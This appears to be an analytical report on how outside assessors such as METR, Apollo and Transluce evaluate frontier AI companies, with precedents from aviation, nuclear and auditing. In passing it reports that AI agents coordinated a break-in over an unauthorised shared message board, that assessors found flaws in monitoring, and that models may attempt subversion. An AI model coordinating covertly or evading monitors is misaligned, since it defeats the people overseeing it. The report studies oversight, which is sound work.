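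For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received access to four companies' most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, without waiting for model releases.

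### The September pledges and Anthropic's arrangement

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress. As a first step, he proposed embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a company for months with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI and spoke of "employee-like access".

In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control in negotiations over what outside reviewers could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

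Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR that gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits to Anthropic's outside evaluators. The company worries that details of the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It generally tries to share these details after an internal review if the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

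METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR considers a redaction excessive, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted text.

Other assessors get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- Assessors in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
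- Assessors in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- METR, the only assessor in the top tier so far, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

Anthropic compared METR's work inside the company to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admitted that the parallel was imperfect. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners have legal powers to demand records, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them.

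### OpenAI's programme of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. It promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the evaluation, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Their tasks differ widely:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to test the four claims about subversion that it agreed on with OpenAI. It will publish one report on the incentives that training creates and another on evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion.
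- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards. It will include failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. A second assessment is to examine whether the monitors recognise such behaviour, but its scope was still under discussion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).
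- Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are sufficient. In 2027 it plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will monitor training runs, help remove unwanted behaviour and work on alignment. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

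Goodfire's task is useful, but it is closer to consulting than to assessment. Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cited a report in The Information, a technology publication, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. Brundage and colleagues want to require auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they assess, and readers of Goodfire's findings would want to know about an offer of that size.

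Apollo's terms show most clearly what an embedded assessor at OpenAI can do. Apollo will see relevant code and datasets, and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and any available reasoning traces. It can also query intermediate checkpoints. Its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

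That promise is hard to enforce. Apollo can judge whether OpenAI has a genuine reason for redacting a passage in Apollo's report, because Apollo has already seen the evidence. But if OpenAI withholds a record from the start, Apollo has to take the reason on trust and may not even know the record exists.

OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Suppose 100 people worked on a training run and four of them know that someone skipped a test. An assessor who interviewed 20 people chosen at random would have about a 60% chance of meeting at least one of the four. If OpenAI chose the 20, the chance could be anything from zero to 100%, and the assessor would not know what it was. Suggesting candidates would help Apollo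 only if it already suspected who knew about the skipped test.

Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI provides a formal attestation or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If an employee mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report. But readers who learn only that OpenAI refused an attestation can't tell whether the missing fact is trivial or alarming.

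OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but again, it may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

### Is this employee-level access?

Critics think OpenAI has fallen far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She compared their position to that of an employee who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers and had no Slack.

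Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. Transluce has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

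OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list and can request statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

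The critics are right that the pilot falls short of what was promised. OpenAI's own researchers do not need permission to talk to one another, and METR's team at Anthropic works under much more generous rules. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors, but noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge. Apollo also wants employee-level access for independent evaluations, and described the pilot as a first step.

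Whether these limits matter depends on the claim being tested. To test whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo mainly needs the relevant data, rewards and checkpoints, which OpenAI has agreed to provide. Access to Slack would help, but Apollo could probably reach a meaningful conclusion without it. By contrast, the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use covers every model and every week. If Apollo can examine only the agreed models and periods, it can find a counterexample but cannot confirm the whole claim.

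OpenAI's organisational claims get the least scrutiny. Of the announced tasks, only Transluce's study in 2027 directly concerns how the company decides whether to release a model. Until then, no embedded assessor is assigned to check whether a failed alignment test can stop a launch.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI had already let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, who worked under contract with METR. Their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board.

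OpenAI gave them two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. The three of them therefore had at most 18 working days between them, compared with roughly 500 for Apollo's six people over four months. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details. A company can therefore limit what assessors discover without hiding anything, by giving them more records than they have time to read.

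OpenAI also influenced the scope. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. If similar behaviour occurred in other months or on other projects, the team could not have found it.

The terms for publication were better. The team stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the team's conclusions beyond what is noted in the report. Readers therefore have nearly all of what the team considered important, though the team may have missed a good deal.

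The team described what the agents did and how they reasoned. According to The Decoder, METR believes that to find out why models behave this way, investigators also need to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. METR would also like developers to remove part of the training data and test whether the behaviour changes. Such experiments would require the developer's computing power and cooperation as well as its records.

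A second exercise at OpenAI overlapped with this investigation. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the company's internal monitoring. They had access to code, documents and some technical staff, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the assessors had not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The assessors were not allowed to disclose those redactions, so Apollo's right to explain what is missing is a clear improvement.

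### Why companies limit access, and how assessors can work within the limits

AI companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Their training methods are very valuable to competitors, and an evaluator who works at one company this year may work at another the next. Criminals could exploit details of a safeguard's weaknesses. Customers have not agreed to let outsiders read their conversations. If a company shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider, it may lose the right to keep that advice out of court, which matters to OpenAI now that California is suing it.

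Companies can use the same reasons as excuses to withhold information. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Assessors therefore need ways to use secret evidence without releasing it.

The simplest way to protect confidential material is to have assessors read it on site. In the monitoring exercise at OpenAI, company staff accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI's devices and never took them off the premises. This makes theft harder, but it also lets the company see which files the assessors open, and a chaperone may discourage an employee from speaking frankly.

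Assessors can also split their teams. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some members, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. METR has walled off its six evaluators at Anthropic even from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. Splitting a team reduces leaks but leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. Cooling-off periods before evaluators can join one of the company's rivals would also protect the company's secrets and the assessor's independence.

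A third method is for the company to run the assessor's program on its data without giving the assessor the data. METR's proposed search of training data could work this way. The assessor would supply a classifier that looks for episodes resembling the incident, and the company would run it and share only the count. Special hardware can hide the assessor's test from the company and the company's data from the assessor, and can produce a signed record of which program ran. Brundage and colleagues also propose using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share, though the poor summaries in the Hugging Face investigation are a reason to check such work by hand.

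The assessor still has to know that the company supplied the right data. A company can record a digital fingerprint of its training data when training begins, and the fingerprint will no longer match if anyone later changes the data. But a matching fingerprint does not prove that the company included everything, or that it trained the model in question on that data.

Redacting a report and explaining the redactions lets assessors see the evidence while readers learn roughly what is missing. The redactions can still leave out a lot, as in METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and was separate from the embedded programme. METR saw data on training and computing power, as well as the results of unreleased models. It reported seeing no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little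 confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of such obstacles, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against showing it to a second assessor. Brundage and colleagues propose giving unredacted audit reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. If another qualified team could read METR's full report under the same confidentiality rules, it could tell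 the public whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions.

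## How far can an assessor rely on insiders?

An assessor can learn from records only what someone wrote down, and a large AI company has more records than any outside team can read. Employees can say which ones matter and carry out part of the assessment themselves. Other companies in the industry can also lend people who know the technology. These insiders make an assessor more likely to find problems because they know where to look. But they depend on the company for their salaries or on the industry for their next job, so what they find may never reach the public.

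### What employees know

Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a letter from 20 House Democrats for this account, which they took from The New York Times. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from the group's leader, Greg Casar, did not mention the warnings. An assessor who had talked to either employee could have asked for the monitoring logs before the break-in.

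Employees also expose a good deal of corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, compared with about 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed more than auditors did. Auditors had a legal right to see the accounts, so their low share suggests that access to records is not enough if nobody points to the right ones.

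Money made employees more likely to expose fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep a share of what it recovers, and this applies to much of health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. But of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

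The study covers only frauds that someone exposed, so it can't show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet. Fraud is also easier to recognise than a dangerous model. An accountant who sees a forged invoice knows it is wrong, whereas two competent researchers may disagree about whether a monitor is good enough.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry.

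The dismissals followed a search for a leak. On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security team then asked the three to unlock their personal phones and named Ryan Greenblatt, who was at Redwood at the time, as the suspected leaker. The team found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI fired all three about a week later.

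OpenAI's stated reason was that they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. The researchers tell a different story:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
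- Balesni said that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that it suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. He had shared a proposal on keeping models' reasoning readable with Greenblatt, but says that he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed access for her work, and says that she asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier and reported the one sensitive message she opened by mistake.

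On 9 October, OpenAI replied to the three fired researchers' public letter, saying that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement. OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies being the source of the leak.

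Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three allegedly mishandled, and the researchers say it gave them no written explanation. The company's wording suggests that it objected partly to something in the contact with outside evaluators. Wang's case seems to be about something else, so the reasons for one dismissal may not explain the others.

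The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI still included METR among the four assessors it named in November, but with a narrower task than METR had proposed. In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

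Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand, and he has a stake in the dispute, but it is plausible. Even a justified dismissal can frighten the remaining staff, because they can't see the reasons for it and have to guess what is allowed. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, called this an early test of OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but he pointed out that it would have said so whether or not it agreed.

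Korbak called the disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect a source if someone steals a phone. But once a message is gone, an employee can't use it to prove that he followed the rules, and an assessor can't use it to support a finding.

### Who talks, and to whom

Employees who approach an assessor on their own initiative are a biased sample. Suppose 200 people work on a model and 40 of them are worried about its safety. If 30% of the worried employees and 5% of the others contact the assessor, it hears from 12 people who are worried and 8 who are not. It may conclude that most of the staff are worried, when only a fifth are.

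Now suppose the company fires someone for talking to outsiders, and worried employees become as reluctant to speak as everyone else. Only two of the 40 come forward. An assessor that counted complaints would see them fall from 12 to two and might think the company had become safer, although the model hadn't changed.

Fear also makes the assessor less likely to learn a particular fact. Suppose four of the worried employees know that someone skipped a test. If each has a 30% chance of coming forward, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If fear lowers each one's chance to 5%, it is 19%. This assumes they decide independently. If they talk first, all four may stay silent.

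A biased sample matters much less if the assessor treats a tip as a lead. If one employee says that someone skipped a test, the assessor can look for the missing result. But because of the bias, volunteers can't tell the assessor how common a practice is, such as how many teams work around a release gate, even if they are all honest.

What assessors hear also depends on whom insiders choose to tell, and people confide in those they already know and trust. The insiders who confide in evaluators are therefore often safety researchers, who can describe a model's behaviour in detail but may know little about how the company stores its weights or pressures a product team to meet a deadline. Someone who does know may never have heard of an evaluator such as METR, or may prefer to call a journalist.

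Assessors also can't publish everything they hear, and even asking the company for an attestation, as Apollo may have to at OpenAI, can expose a source. If only three people knew that a monitor was off in the second week of May, and Apollo asks about that week, OpenAI can guess that one of them talked. Apollo would do better to ask for every gap in monitoring over the past year. The answer would include that week, and the request would look routine.

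### The law protects some disclosures

Ordinary American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out that these laws did little for the employees, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had put nearly $2 million of vested shares at risk by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

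California closed part of this gap in January 2026, when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect. Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports.

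If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Without this rule, retaliation is very hard to prove. In January, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues noted that almost no one in her position could prove retaliation.

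California's whistleblower protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can act on the problem, but not reports to outside evaluators such as METR or Apollo. An employee who tells an outside evaluator about a failed monitor therefore has less protection than one who tells the government. The protection also covers only employees with safety duties, so an engineer on a product team may be left out.

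Other laws fill some of the gaps. Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects its employees if they tell a manager or the federal government about conduct they reasonably believe defrauds shareholders. A deliberately false safety statement in the prospectus could qualify. In the European Union, workers who report breaches of the AI Act can claim protection under a general whistleblower directive, which also covers contractors.

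The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further than the existing federal law. It would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff. They could report breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Grassley tried to get the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent in September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

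### When employees do the assessing

In American aviation, the assessor, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has long delegated part of its work on new aircraft to the manufacturers' own engineers. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed the employees who checked on the FAA's behalf whether designs met the agency's rules. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role when it was developing the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45.

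The FAA had practical reasons to rely on Boeing's engineers. They knew the aircraft far better than a government inspector could, and in 2019 the FAA's acting head estimated that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far with each activation, but did not send the FAA updated safety documents describing the change. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the extension, but key certification engineers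 and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. The training officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of warning signs. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that the FAA's representatives at Boeing who knew of this had passed it on, although the rules did not clearly require them to. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

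Boeing's staff had therefore discovered much of what the FAA needed to know, and the system failed mainly at reporting it. However, the committee that the transportation secretary appointed to review the process defended delegation, and delegation did not cause all of the failure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. They dealt with the agency as Boeing's pilots, so they could have misled it under any system. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

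Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it at a large manufacturer. These employees may contact the agency directly, and the law forbids managers to interfere with them. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced but not removed opportunities for retaliation, because managers could still influence these employees' pay and their ranking for layoffs.

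AI assessors already rely on employees in a similar way, though without the formal delegation. For its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR read a draft review by the company's internal stress-testing team. OpenAI says an alignment evaluation can block a model's internal use, and its own staff run that evaluation. Such teams may be excellent at finding problems, but before an assessor relies on their conclusions, it should find out who sets their pay, who can dismiss them and whether they may contact the assessor without asking a manager. It also needs a rule about changes made after an evaluation, because developers update models and safeguards much more often than Boeing updates aircraft. A team that assessed a harmless tool in March may not hear that someone gave it new permissions in May.

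### Reviewers from the same industry

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police themselves. INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years, for about two weeks. Some members are INPO staff, and others are managers and operators on loan from other utilities. The team watches and interviews the plant's staff, then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

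INPO keeps the grades from the public. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the government could also withhold the INPO reports it held, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and would not normally make them public. But the utilities' chief executives see one another's grades. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed all the chief executives each company's grades by name. Poor grades could also raise a utility's property insurance premiums, because the utilities' mutual insurer took grades into account when setting them.

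Reviewers borrowed from other plants are good at finding problems. They can tell a rehearsed routine from a real one, and staff may speak more freely to someone who does the same job. Confidentiality also helps, because a plant can admit a mistake without it becoming public. But reviewers may go easy on each other in their reports, because they know that their own plant will be reviewed next and that outsiders will not find out.

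At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO found serious faults for years but could not get the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to correct them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric, and the company's two top executives left within weeks. Pressure from other chief executives was enough only after the regulator closed the plant.

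American reactors became much more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically and unexpectedly about seven times a year, and by 2000 many went a whole year without such a shutdown. Plants produced around 90% of their maximum output in the early 2000s, up from less than 60% in 1980. Rees gave INPO much of the credit for the early improvement. But the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and later many owners began to sell power in competitive markets, where an idle reactor loses money. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. INPO also missed some serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the government's inspectors had noticed the damage.

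After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical manufacturers adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. At first it had no outside checks and no explicit penalties for members that ignored it. The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members had not reduced their pollution faster than non-members, and perhaps more slowly. Pollution is only one part of safety, but the result suggests that an industry programme without inspections or penalties achieves little.

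### Could AI companies review each other?

INPO worked under conditions that AI developers share only in part.

| Condition | Nuclear utilities in the 1980s | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster at one company hurts them all | Yes; Three Mile Island turned the public against the whole industry | Partly; the Hugging Face break-in led to demands for rules on every developer, but rivals may also win the customers |
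| Companies can share secrets safely | Mostly; they sold power in separate regions | No; details of a model's design are among their most valuable secrets |
| A regulator can shut down the worst | Yes | Not through a licence that every developer needs |
| Everyone agrees on measures of performance | Largely; shutdowns and radiation doses are easy to count | No |
| Insurance depends on the grade | Yes, through a mutual insurer | No |

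Competition is probably the hardest problem. Utilities could lend each other a shift manager for two weeks without losing customers, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is likely to let a rival's engineer read its training code. The leak that preceded the dismissals at OpenAI was about a model's design, and Anthropic withholds the same kind of information even from METR, which builds no competing models.

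AI developers can still review each other from the outside. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's models were more willing to help with simulated misuse than its own models were, while OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Neither company seems to have withheld criticism out of courtesy, and a competitor has an obvious reason to publish a rival's faults. But such tests cover only models' behaviour, so they could not have shown whether OpenAI monitored its agents properly, which is the kind of problem an INPO team looks for.

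Retired staff and people on leave might also help an assessor. They know how training runs go wrong, and a long cooling-off period would give them fewer reasons to help a rival. But there are not many of them yet, and most hold shares in a former employer. Without a regulator, a poor grade from them would also carry no more weight than the early warnings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) did at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

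### Working with insiders

An assessor should publish an employee's claim as fact only after finding other evidence for it. Logs, dated messages and a repeated test are the best evidence. A second witness who saw the event also helps, but five people who heard the same rumour count as one source. If the assessor can't confirm a serious claim, it can still report that it asked for the relevant records and whether it got them.

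Staff also need a way to reach the assessor that their employer does not control. The assessor should run it on its own systems and keep the messages, so that neither side has to rely on memory or on a personal phone. The contract between the company and the assessor should state what employees may discuss without permission, list exceptions such as customer data and model architecture, and forbid retaliation for anything within those limits. If the company later dismisses someone who has dealt with the assessor, an outsider acceptable to both could examine the reasons in confidence and say publicly whether they are sound. With such a review, OpenAI would not have had to publish personnel files in October, and its remaining staff would not have had to rely only on the company's account.

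An assessor should state in its report how it chose its witnesses. For example, it might say that 240 people worked on a training run and that it drew 40 names at random. Of those 40, 31 agreed to talk, five declined, and the company would not make the other four available. The assessor should also say whether a manager or lawyer sat in on the interviews and which teams it never reached. In its 2025 review, METR disclosed that it had interviewed only one employee, so readers could see how little to rely on the interview evidence. The assessor should leave names out of the report, and if a team is so small that even a count would identify someone, it can combine that team with another.

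## Do personal ties between assessor and assessed help or harm?

Employees confide more readily in assessors they already know. An assessor with friends or former colleagues at a company may therefore find more of its problems, but may also be more reluctant to publish them. Economists have studied such ties in auditing, credit analysis, factory inspection and banking, and found that they made assessments worse in some of these fields and better in others.

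### How much silence can better information make up for?

Suppose an assessor with no ties to a company finds 50% of its problems and reports 95% of those. By DeAngelo's formula, outsiders then hear about 47.5% of the problems. If an assessor with good connections at the company finds 80%, it needs to report only about 59% of what it finds (47.5 ÷ 80) to tell outsiders as much.

If personal ties help an assessor find fewer problems, it has much less room to withhold findings. An assessor that finds 55% of the problems must report 86% of those to match an assessor without ties. Ties can even lower discovery, because people tend to ask a trusted friend fewer questions. If the connected assessor finds only 45% of the problems, it will report fewer than the assessor without ties even if it reports everything it finds.

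The formula also counts every problem equally, although a friend is most likely to hold back the worst ones. Suppose a company has 90 minor problems and ten serious ones. The connected assessor finds 72 minor problems and eight serious ones, and reports all 72 minor ones but only two serious ones. That is 74 reported problems, while the stranger reports 47.5 on average. But the stranger's average includes nearly five serious problems, more than twice as many as the connected assessor reports.

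### Where ties did harm

Some of the best data on auditors' ties come from China, where individual auditors sign their reports and their education is on public record. Guan, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, compared auditors who had attended the same university as a client's executives with those who had not. The connected auditors were more likely to give favourable opinions, especially to companies in financial distress. The connected auditors' clients were also more likely to correct their earnings downward later.

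*Do social ties between external auditors and audit committee members affect audit quality?*, by He, Pittman and colleagues, examines auditors' ties to the directors who oversee the audit. The working-paper version covers 6,998 company-years (one company's accounts for one year) between 2004 and 2010. In about 18% of them, an auditor and a member of the audit committee had attended the same university. Companies with such a tie had one-third lower odds of receiving a modified opinion, in which the auditor adds a warning or withholds full approval, after adjusting for size, debts, profits and other features. That is equivalent to a drop from roughly 8% of companies to 5.5%.

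The connected auditors gave fewer warnings, but not merely because they raised fewer false alarms. They also approved more accounts that turned out to be wrong. The odds that a company later had to correct its accounts were 36% higher where there was a tie, which means the probability was roughly 14% rather than 11%. Regulators also punished these companies for misreporting more often.

He and colleagues doubted that the auditors had been deliberately corrupt. Auditors with ties to the committee earned fees only about 3% higher, or some 16,000 yuan, while an auditor who approved false accounts could lose their licence or even go to prison. It seemed more likely that the auditors felt obliged to return a favour, or trusted what the committee told them too readily. If so, the ties made auditors less likely to find problems as well as less likely to report them.

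The evidence that closer ties do more harm is weaker. The effects seemed concentrated where the connected director chaired the committee or had an accounting background, but most direct comparisons between stronger and weaker ties were not statistically significant. Some auditing studies also link ties to better results. He and colleagues cite Korean research in which auditors' ties to chief executives were associated with more reliable earnings figures, and a study that found fewer weaknesses in financial controls where former audit partners sat on the audit committee. The second result may not apply to ties such as those between old classmates, who may lack a former partner's knowledge of how audits work.

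School ties did less damage when the audit firm was large or based far from the client, according to CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing*, a summary of both Chinese studies. A large firm has more reputation to lose, and an auditor from another city probably sees less of the client socially.

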